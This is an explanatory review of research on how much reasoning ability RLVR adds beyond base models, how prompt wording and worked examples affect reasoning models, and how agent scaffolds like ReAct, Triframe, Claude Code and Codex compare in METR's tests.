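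Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the two effects separately in another 1.5-billion-parameter model. Strict accuracy counted only correct answers in the required format, while lenient accuracy counted correct answers in any format. After a short training run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so the model had mostly improved at following the format. When they restarted training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a smaller improvement but one in mathematics.

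They also collected 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once. But its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, and it solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts. The untrained model had narrowly missed these problems on its first try, so the result is weak evidence about problems far beyond a base model's ability.

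The study's most direct evidence of absorption comes from few-shot prompting. Worked examples raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, and RLVR without examples raised it to 76.0%. On MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, and RLVR raised it to 61.4%. Prompting achieved nearly all of the training gain on GSM8K, the easier test, and about a third of it on MATH-500. Giving the trained model examples did not help on either test and lowered its MATH-500 score to 45.0%.

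### Getting the reasoning without training

If the base model already has the ability, methods other than reinforcement learning should be able to bring it out. One such method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete response to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Because there are too many possible responses to list, the method generates a draft, repeatedly regenerates parts of it, and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns a higher overall probability.

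*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that base models using power sampling matched, and sometimes beat, RLVR-trained models when each model gave a single answer, without further training or outside checking. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) made the method more than ten times faster and concluded that the reasoning ability credited to reinforcement learning is largely present in the base model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that power sampling targets the same distribution as ideal reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own confidence in its response.

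A probable response can still be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues got much less from power sampling on harder problems. On MATH-500, it raised the scores of three base models by 2 to 4 points, but the trained versions remained roughly 10 points ahead. On the AIME, it gave no consistent improvement and increased the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have contributed to that increase, but the trained models had the same limit.

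Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of a response where training made a difference. They let the 4-billion-parameter base model write each answer, but wherever the trained model preferred a different next token, they used that token instead. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the AIME score from 10.0% to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Making the base model do the same raised its score to 13.2%, which accounts for about 35% of the gain from RLVR. Supplying the opening word is a prompting trick much like "Let's think step by step", and RLVR trained the model to use it unprompted.

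The rest was harder to copy. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, often before checking its work. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, that model's score fell to 4.5%. The base model could write nearly all of a successful solution, but it needed the trained model to make a few choices at the right moments. Those choices also made its responses nearly twice as long, so some of the gain came from extra run-time computation. This is strong evidence that RLVR uses existing skills. It doesn't show that a user could have got the same result by prompting, because nobody has found a rule for making those choices without the trained model.

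Another method, steering, changes a model's internal activity while it runs but leaves its parameters alone. Du and colleagues identified patterns of activity that training had strengthened, most of them connected with layout and the start of new steps. Adding these patterns to the untrained model raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so steering mainly reproduced the improvement in format. They also found patterns that the trained model needed for arithmetic, but adding those to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain.

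Other studies of models' internal activity reach conflicting conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns related to reasoning that were nearly absent early in training and clearly present by the end, and interprets them as behaviour that RLVR built from scratch. Internal evidence can't settle the question alone, because a model that develops a new pattern may already have been able to solve the same problems another way.

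### From no successes to nearly all

The case for new ability rests on problems that a model never solved before training. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues wrote in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that this expansion appeared on tasks the base model handled poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They added that such evidence often comes from large, mixed sets of training problems, which makes it hard to tell what produced the new ability.

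They therefore built a more controlled test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and new puzzles, so no model could have learned the solutions from existing text. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a particular sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters, given 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, solved none of them.

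Ordinary RLVR failed on these puzzles because every attempt earned zero, which gave no training signal. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. This helped at first, but progress soon levelled off with less than 1% of programs fully correct. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising abruptly, and the trained model went on to solve every test puzzle.

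Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 puzzles. For a single puzzle, 128 failures still allow a true success rate as high as about 2.3% (3 divided by 128, a standard rule for a 95% upper limit). The 12,800 failures together are much stronger evidence and put the average rate below roughly 0.02%. At that rate, a user would need about 3,000 attempts for an even chance of solving a typical puzzle. The untrained model could in principle have produced a correct solution, but ordinary use would not have found one.

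Partial credit gave the model more guidance than the right-or-wrong rewards that Yue and colleagues studied, which limits what the experiment shows about ordinary RLVR. But the result suggests that some of the limits in earlier studies came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Partial credit brought the model to the point where it occasionally succeeded, and training could then continue with right-or-wrong rewards.

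On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit produced no complete solutions. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzles. Practice at matching patterns prepared the model for the colour-sequence puzzles, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. In a separate set of tasks, writing programs to simulate bouncing balls, a trained model could combine skills it had practised separately. On some new combinations, it got 60% to 70% of problems right, up from almost none before training. It still scored near zero when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The new ability seems to have developed from related skills that the model already had.

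### Long solutions from short steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use multiplication to explain how this could happen. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which is roughly 70 times as high.

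They tested this with four invented systems of symbolic calculation, including a simplified cipher machine and a notation for knitting. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed 128 times before training, 22.6% became solvable, meaning that the model succeeded at least 12.5% of the time. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on each step. Some models got worse at single operations they had mastered, which fits the losses that Yue and colleagues saw.

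Wang and colleagues count this as new ability because they define an ability as absent if a model never succeeds in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues, who made as many as 1,024 attempts, might classify the same model differently. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many failed attempts show that a model lacks an ability.

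In practice, the answer depends on how many attempts the user can make and check. For someone who makes one attempt, training raises the chance of success from almost zero to about one in six. Someone who can make a thousand attempts and has a program to check them could have solved the problem before training. On longer problems, though, even a thousand attempts are too few. A ten-step problem would take about 170,000 attempts on average at 30% success per step, and about 35 at 70%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because errors in real reasoning aren't independent and a model may notice and correct them. But it shows how training that only strengthens existing skills can make a long task practical for the first time.

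### Longer runs and harder problems

Sceptics can also argue that Yue and colleagues' runs were too short. The longest run in their table had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. In the factory experiment, 450 steps of training with the final reward would have shown almost no improvement. But more training doesn't automatically help, since in Yue and colleagues' run the total number of problems the model could solve kept falling as training went on. The choice of training problems appears to matter as much as the number of steps.

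*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed others that the base model could solve, and the losses increasingly cancelled out the gains as training continued. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and if it does, it still has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. Chance is a less likely explanation for another result. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

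*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar account of why earlier studies disagreed. Ordinary training relies heavily on what the base model already learned and improves performance most on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but the model forgets how to solve some easy ones. It forgets less on tasks unlike the training material, so the extension shows up in pass@k there. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that developers treat keeping rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate aims, because a single reward for correct answers mainly strengthens already reliable solutions. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

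These results make it hard to argue that RLVR can never add ability. Nearly all of the evidence still fits the weaker claim that most of the gain in typical published runs came from ability the models already had.

### Skipping the thinking

Even in a finished reasoning model, the long chain of thought may do more for reliability than for the range of problems the model can solve. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The model normally reasons at length in a marked section and then writes its solution. In their method, NoThinking, they filled in that section with a statement that the model had finished thinking, so it went straight to the solution.

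Ma and colleagues found that NoThinking did worse than normal thinking on most of the tests when each had one attempt. The gap shrank with more attempts and closed at the largest number they tried, which was between 16 and 64 depending on the test. NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens. On two tests of formal proof, it did as well as thinking even with a single attempt. When they limited both methods to about 700 tokens on a set of competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9%, although a limit that low stops a long chain of thought before it can finish.

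With NoThinking, the model still scored well above an ordinary model of the same size and design on the AIME and a programming benchmark, even over many attempts, so something it had learned from R1 remained useful without the long reasoning. Because it had learned by distillation, the result can't show what reinforcement learning alone would have added. It does show that a reasoning model's default behaviour isn't always the best use of its tokens, and that a very simple change to the text it continues from can still improve on that behaviour when there is a way to choose among several attempts.

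### What small models can show about frontier ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. To compare a model before and after training, researchers need the base model, a version of it trained in a known way, and often hundreds of attempts at each problem. The companies with the most capable models generally keep their base models and training details private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

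Experiments with small models show that reinforcement learning can double a model's score mainly by getting it to format answers properly and use its existing skills more consistently, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a frontier model has gained an ability. Training can also take a model from no successes in thousands of attempts to nearly perfect performance, so a base model's failures don't set a firm limit on what its developer can train it to do.

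These experiments are much less useful for estimating how much of a frontier model's improvement is new. Many used models from the Qwen family, mathematics problems and responses of a few thousand tokens. Leading developers train larger models for longer, on more kinds of task, which could make the new share of the improvement larger or smaller. A stronger base model has more ability to draw out, but it also occasionally solves harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more to build on. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce the new reasoning that they had not found.

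Task length is probably the most important difference. Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing ability comes from problems a model can solve in a few pages of text, often within a few hundred attempts. Frontier models now work on software and research tasks with hundreds of steps. If success depends on getting most of those steps right, a base model's chance of completing the whole task may be too small to detect in any practical number of attempts, even if it can do each step.

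## Experiments with prompt wording on reasoning models

A prompt can get a model to reason before answering, specify what a good answer looks like, or supply information the model doesn't have. Reasoning models reason without being asked, so wording that only triggers reasoning should have lost most of its value. Training is less likely to replace a description of a user's particular task or a fact the model has never seen.

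Most real prompts do several of these jobs at once. A worked example demonstrates a way of reasoning, shows the expected format, and may contain useful facts. The most informative experiments therefore change one part of a prompt at a time and test the same change on models with and without reasoning training.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

The closest thing to a direct test uses Medprompt, Microsoft's recipe for multiple-choice medical questions. For each new question, a program searches a bank of solved questions for those closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt as examples. Each example includes a chain of thought that GPT-4 wrote earlier and that led to the right answer. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times, with the choices in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. Shuffling the choices counters language models' slight preference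 for certain positions in a list.

Microsoft added these techniques one at a time on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 81.7% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 83.9% |
| Randomly chosen examples with chains of thought | 87.3% |
| Similar examples with chains of thought | 88.4% |
| Similar examples with chains of thought, and voting over shuffled choices | 90.2% |

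The chains of thought added 3.4 points, more than any other step.

In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) then gave the test to o1-preview. In their main table, GPT-4 Turbo scores 81.4% with five examples in the prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt, while o1-preview scores 96.0% with a zero-shot prompt.

The 96.0% appears to include a gain from majority voting, however. In the detailed results, o1-preview scored 94.9% when it answered each plain question once, and a majority vote over 15 answers raised that by 1.1 points to 96.0%. One of Microsoft's charts also labels the headline result a zero-shot ensemble, meaning a vote. On two other tests, the headline scores are within 0.1 points of those for a tailored prompt plus voting. The better figure for o1-preview without any prompting technique is therefore 94.9%. That is still 4.7 points above GPT-4 Turbo with the full Medprompt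 recipe, and o1-preview cost less to run.

### The same techniques applied to o1-preview

Nori and colleagues also tried parts of the recipe on o1-preview, along with a tailored prompt. They explained in the prompt that the questions tested knowledge and clinical reasoning for a licensing exam, asked the model to think deeply, and required a single-letter answer. The table gives o1-preview's score with the plain question and the percentage-point change from each technique. MedMCQA is another large set of medical questions, and MMLU is a general knowledge test with a medical section.

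| Technique | MedQA | MedMCQA | Japanese licensing exam | MMLU, medical | US sample exam | US self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question (score) | 94.9% | 81.4% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Five random examples | −1.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Five similar examples | −2.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Tailored prompt | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
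| Vote over 15 answers | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Tailored prompt and vote | +1.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

Examples helped on some tests and hurt on more. The largest loss came on MedQA, from the similar examples that Medprompt would have chosen. Tailored wording helped slightly on most tests. Voting helped on all six tests, which makes it the most reliable result, because many of the other changes are tiny. A change of 0.2 points on MedQA is two or three questions, and a change of 1.6 points on the 275-question Japanese exam is about four.

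The published results include no test of examples with chains of thought written by the model itself. This omission is important because such examples had helped GPT-4 most, and they are what o1-preview's training seems most likely to have made redundant. OpenAI had advised users not to ask o1 for a chain of thought. The experiment shows that o1-preview did very well without these examples, but not what they would have added.

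Nori and colleagues tried to change how long o1-preview reasoned. In one prompt, they claimed to be in an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer. In the other, they asked the model to take its time and said they would be "very sad" if it hurried and got the answer wrong. With the slower prompt, the model used more reasoning tokens and scored 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on four of five tests than it did with the quick one. But compared with the plain question, the slower prompt raised scores by an average of only about 0.2 points across the five tests. This means o1-preview was already reasoning for about as long as was useful on these questions by default.

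### Other differences between the models, and the test's ceiling

OpenAI released o1-preview ten months after GPT-4 Turbo, and the two models may differ in much more than reasoning training. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without reasoning training, gives some idea of how much other improvements mattered. On the Japanese exam, it scored 92.7% zero-shot, the same as GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, it scored 97.4% zero-shot, ahead of both GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt (95.2%) and o1-preview (97.0%). Some of Medprompt's advantage had therefore disappeared without reasoning training. On MedQA, however, GPT-4o scored 84.4% zero-shot and about 92% with Medprompt, both below the 94.9% that o1-preview scored without Medprompt.

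The other difficulty is that a model scoring 94.9% can gain at most 5.1 points. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of a model's errors that prompting removes:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{prompted score} - \text{default score}}{100 - \text{default score}}$$

On MedQA, Medprompt added 8.5 points to GPT-4's zero-shot score and removed 46% of its errors. Voting added 1.1 points to o1-preview's score and removed 22% of its errors. The benefit of the best technique thus fell by almost nine tenths in points, but by about half in the share of errors removed. Even the smaller drop may be exaggerated, because no prompt can fix errors on MedQA questions that are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

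MedMCQA left more room for improvement. Medprompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 72.4% with five examples to 79.1%, removing 24% of its errors. For o1-preview, the best combination was a tailored prompt with voting, which removed 14% of errors, while the tailored prompt alone removed about 5%. Most of o1-preview's gain therefore came from answering each question 15 times, which uses more run-time computation and has little to do with wording.

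### Prompts for writing code

*Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests 11 published prompting approaches on two models of about the same age: GPT-4o and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model from OpenAI. Researchers had designed most of the approaches for weaker models. Wang and colleagues ran each one three times and averaged the results.

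Three of the approaches tested on HumanEval's 164 programming problems did more than change the prompt's wording. AgentCoder uses separate model calls to write the tests and the program, then runs the tests and returns any failures for the model to fix. Self-collaboration divides the work among an analyst, a coder and a tester, all played by the same model. LDB runs the program in small blocks and shows the model the value of each variable along the way. Wang and colleagues also ran all three without the test results or the rounds of correction.

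| Approach | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, no test feedback | o1-mini | o1-mini, no test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90.4% | – | 93.9% | – |
| Chain of thought | 91.5% | – | 94.1% | – |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 87.8% | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9% | 90.2% | 95.7% | 94.1% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 91.5% | 96.3% | 94.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting added little to GPT-4o or o1-mini. OpenAI blocks requests for o1-mini's own chain of thought, so Wang and colleagues gave it one written by GPT-4o, and the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best approach added 5.9 points to GPT-4o's score and 2.4 points (about four problems) to o1-mini's. Without test feedback, each approach lost most or all of its advantage, and AgentCoder did worse than giving the model only the problem. The gains had come from finding out whether the code worked rather than from the elaborate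 instructions.

Nearly 40% of o1-mini's wrong zero-shot answers failed because the standard grading software couldn't process their formatting, which never happened with GPT-4o. If those programs were otherwise correct, proper formatting would have raised o1-mini's score from 93.9% to about 96%, roughly what LDB achieved with about four times the running time.

Formatting mattered far more when the models translated code from Python to Java. Zero-shot, GPT-4o scored 0% and o1-mini 8.5%, largely because the test required a single function and the models tended to write a whole Java class. One worked example raised their scores to 77.6% and 80.3%, presumably by showing them the required format, since it could hardly have taught either model Java. From Java to Python, where the default format was acceptable, both models scored about 94% zero-shot, and the example changed their scores by about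 a point or less.

Feedback also had to be accurate. UniTrans, which has the model write its own tests for the translated program, scored 81.7% with GPT-4o but only 68.2% with o1-mini, well below o1-mini's score with one example. Wang and colleagues checked the output by hand and found that the model's tests sometimes misrepresented the original program. For o1-mini, only LostinTransl did better than prompting with one example in both translation directions. It used the benchmark's own tests for feedback, which gave it information about the grading that an ordinary user wouldn't have. Even so, it improved Python-to-Java translation by only 0.3 points.

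The two models differed most on code summarisation, in which they described a function in a short comment. A language model graded the comments from 1 to 5. In both Java and Python, all five prompting techniques raised GPT-4o's average grade and lowered o1-mini's. For Java, asking the model to criticise and correct its own comment raised GPT-4o's grade from 4.14 to 4.42 and lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 3.76. With its best prompt, GPT-4o also scored higher than o1-mini did with any prompt.

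Reasoning training had therefore not replaced good prompting on this task. One likely reason is that o1-mini often described its reasoning when the task called for a single short comment. Summaries are also poorly suited to RLVR because they have no single correct answer that a program can check. But a language model's grades are less reliable than software tests, and o1-mini was an early reasoning model.

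### Worked examples with newer models

Evidence from 2026 seems to weaken the case against worked examples. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested nine language models on five classification tasks, including sorting news stories by topic and detecting sarcasm in tweets. For two of the models, they also compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the five tasks, calculated from their results. The direct prompt asks for a label, and the other adds "Let's think step by step".

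| Model and prompt | No examples | Four examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, direct | 88.7% | 89.8% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.2, step by step | 88.5% | 90.6% | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 66.4% | 72.5% | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, step by step | 75.7% | 83.0% | +7.3 |

Without examples, asking the models to think step by step raised the average of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by over 9 points but left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. Examples still helped GPT-5.2 in all ten of its comparisons. The gains were largest on irony and sarcasm, at 3.6 and 3.1 points with step-by-step prompts. The people who wrote the tweets supplied the sarcasm labels, and four examples may have shown the model what those people considered sarcastic. If so, the examples clarified the task in a way that the model could not match by reasoning about a single tweet.

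This is weaker evidence about reasoning models than it looks, because Guo and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning was on, and they limited most responses to 512 tokens, too few for a long chain of thought. GPT-5.2 might gain more or less from examples if it reasoned at length. The results do count against concluding from MedQA alone that examples generally harm advanced models.

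GPT-5.2 was also less sensitive to the choice among seven prompting strategies, with average accuracy ranging only from 88.3% to 90.4%. A strategy that explores a tree of possible lines of reasoning lowered the average for Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 63.1% to 43.3%. On sarcasm, though, an even more elaborate strategy raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 82.8% to 87.4%. That strategy used about 18 times as many tokens as the direct prompt over the five tasks, so some wording could still raise accuracy by making the model do more work.

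### Models without RLVR show the same change

The value of worked examples has also declined in models that never had reasoning training. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the original chain-of-thought experiments. Mathstral specialises in mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are general-purpose models. None is a reasoning model in the sense used here, although all had learned from step-by-step solutions in their training data.

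| Model | Problem alone | Best result with examples from the dataset | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with the model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 74.2% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 87.6% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% | 84.4% |

Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Examples in Mathstral's own style did much less harm, which suggests that imitating a different style of solution interfered with the model's mathematics. Llama, which sometimes gave an answer before working it out, still gained a great deal from both examples and the phrase. The phrase raised Llama's score by 14 points and each of the other models' scores by about 2. In 2022, it had raised text-davinci-002's score on the same benchmark by 30 points.

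The grading method could change the conclusion. When Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen one example, it scored 3.0% if a program searched for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% if the researchers then asked it to state only the final number. Under the first method, Qwen's score rose to 81.1% with 16 examples. Researchers using only that method would have concluded that more examples greatly improved Qwen's mathematics, when the extra examples mostly taught it where to put the answer.

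In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in widely used grading software, which took the last number in a response even when the model had boxed its answer earlier. Once they corrected this, the stronger Qwen2.5 models generally did as well or better without examples, as long as the prompt still told them to reason step by step. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm to the newer models, which suggests that they made little use of the content. Even examples written by DeepSeek-R1 gave little or no improvement over the instruction alone.

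These models also weren't trained with RLVR to reason at length, so RLVR can't be the only cause of the change. Du and colleagues saw examples stop helping a small model after RLVR, but ordinary training on step-by-step solutions can have the same effect. That fits METR's evidence from GPT-4 that training began absorbing the gains from prompting before reasoning models.

### Searching for better prompts automatically

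People wrote most of the prompts in these experiments, so a poor result might only mean that nobody had found the right wording. Automatic prompt optimisation searches more widely. A program tests a prompt on practice questions, has a language model suggest changes, and keeps the versions that score best.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPilot*, automated the search for effective opening words for a model's reasoning. A language model wrote first-person openings, such as "Ok, let's think concisely". A program inserted each one at the start of the reasoning model's chain of thought, measured the results, and combined or rewrote the most successful. Some rewrites strengthened a particular habit, such as planning ahead or expressing uncertainty, and others weakened it. The method only works with models whose reasoning users can begin themselves, such as open models.

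Their most relevant results come from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The other models learned largely by distillation from stronger reasoning models. On four mathematics and science tests, the best opening raised QwQ-32B's average score from 84.2% to 84.8% and shortened its responses by 12%. DSPy, a widely used prompt optimiser, left the average at 84.1% and made the responses 23% longer.

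Li and colleagues chose openings partly for keeping responses short, so a search for accuracy alone might have found a slightly larger improvement. Still, two kinds of automatic search produced almost no improvement on problems like those that reasoning training had rewarded.

The results were different for following instructions. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions and remembers details over a long conversation, the best opening raised QwQ-32B's score from 35.6% to 47.5%. When Li and colleagues encouraged habits that had not worked well on this task, the score fell to 30.6%. On IFEval, which uses simpler instructions that a program can check, the score rose only from 82.0% to 83.6%.

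A model that already reasons at length can therefore still begin reasoning in the wrong way for a task. The 12-point gain on MultiChallenge is the strongest evidence here that wording can still bring out substantial ability in a reasoning model. That gain came from an open 32-billion-parameter model. Developers have since trained larger models for conversations and instructions of this kind, so the gain may be smaller in later models.

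In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked at which changes to prompts help. They collected nearly 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from three optimisation programs, run on five models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. For each pair, they recorded how the prompt changed and how much accuracy rose or fell. They tested 12 features of prompts, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant material, on five types of task.

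Prompts that worked better on one benchmark often failed to help on another. Of the 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type, 11 appeared significant when tested separately, and about three would be expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, both on tasks that require keeping track of a sequence. On those tasks, encouraging the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about 6 points, and adding irrelevant material with a loss of about 6.

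Gong and Wen didn't change one feature at a time, so other changes made in the same revision may account for some of these differences. Their main estimates also combine reasoning models with ordinary ones, so they can't show whether optimisation has become less useful for reasoning models. On mathematics, the starting prompts already averaged 97%, which left little room for improvement. But if improvements rarely transfer from one task to another, developers can't easily train models to apply them generally.

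### Which jobs training has taken over

Training has largely replaced prompting as the way to get models to reason, at least for capable models and problems with checkable answers. In these experiments, "Let's think step by step" and similar requests now have almost no effect on the strongest models. Reasoning step by step helps with a great many problems, so developers could reward it in training without knowing what any particular user would ask.

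OpenAI changed its advice accordingly. According to Nori and colleagues, its 2024 guide to o1 recommended against chain-of-thought prompts and warned that too much retrieved material could make answers worse. The advice against chain-of-thought prompts fits nearly all the later evidence. Leaving out worked examples is less safe as a general rule, because GPT-5.2 showed small but consistent gains from them.

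Users can still change how much a model reasons and how it begins. These changes now add a point or less on most mathematics and medical questions, but they made a larger difference on sarcasm and long conversations. Those tasks are harder to check automatically, and reasoning training probably covered them less thoroughly.

Specifying the task remains mostly the user's job. Developers can train a model to follow instructions more closely and guess better what people usually want, but they can't train it to know whether a particular user needs a Java function or a complete class. When one example raises o1-mini's translation score from 8.5% to 80.3%, the improvement is real for that user, but it doesn't reveal a hidden ability to translate code. Many apparent elicitation gains probably come partly from specifying the task more clearly, especially when an automatic grader accepts only one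 format.

Training has done least to replace information that was unavailable during training, such as a new program's test results, a private document or yesterday's news. Accurate test results improved o1-mini's code, while elaborate instructions without them did not. A developer can train a model to look for such information, but the model can do so only if the software around it lets it search, open files or run code.

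## Scaffold comparisons with the model held fixed

Even if training has absorbed most of what better wording used to add, better scaffolds might still raise scores a great deal because they can supply information that training can't. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several comparisons that test this directly by running one model in multiple scaffolds on the same tasks. Some found almost no difference between scaffolds, while others found gaps of 28 or even 44 percentage points.

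### From a simple loop to Claude Code

Most scaffolds for AI agents build on a loop known as ReAct. Suppose the task is to repair a program that miscalculates dates. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model writes its reasoning and requests an action, perhaps running the program's tests. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses its next action. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens or time.

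Triframe, which METR first developed for o1-preview, calls the model several times before each action. One call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare and rate the proposals. The software then carries out the highest-rated action. The most elaborate scaffold in METR's GPT-4 experiment also chose among several proposed actions at each step.

Codex and Claude Code are commercial coding scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic develop for their own models. Codex runs a loop much like ReAct's, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code first sends the model a long set of standing instructions and descriptions of separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The model may write a to-do list before acting and observing as in ReAct. It can also start subagents, which search the code or plan the next steps in separate conversations. When the main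 conversation grows too long, Claude Code shortens the earlier part so the model can continue.

### METR's comparison on long software tasks

In February 2026, METR published a test of whether these commercial products get much more out of a model than its own general-purpose scaffolds do, as many engineers had assumed. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Preliminary results had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did the reverse, so METR was comparing each commercial product with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed to work better for that model.

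METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is an estimate of how long a skilled person would take, and METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. To compare two scaffolds, METR used a bootstrap, which shows how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the test. METR drew many new sets of tasks at random from the original set, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and calculated both time horizons on each new set.

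Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of these samples, about what one would expect if it and ReAct were equally good. This is the share of samples, not of tasks, and it doesn't measure the size of any difference. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. That favours Triframe, but the difference isn't significant by the usual 95% standard, which requires a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

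Giving Opus 4.5 more tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary time horizon. METR had originally allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, which might have been too few for the commercial scaffolds. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code were still improving somewhat as it approached its limit, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens.

METR also read transcripts of runs in which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own. Some failures came from the scoring software, which had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those. Others came from the way the agents worked. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help, although there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another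 task, which allowed only a few queries to a function, it repeatedly used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

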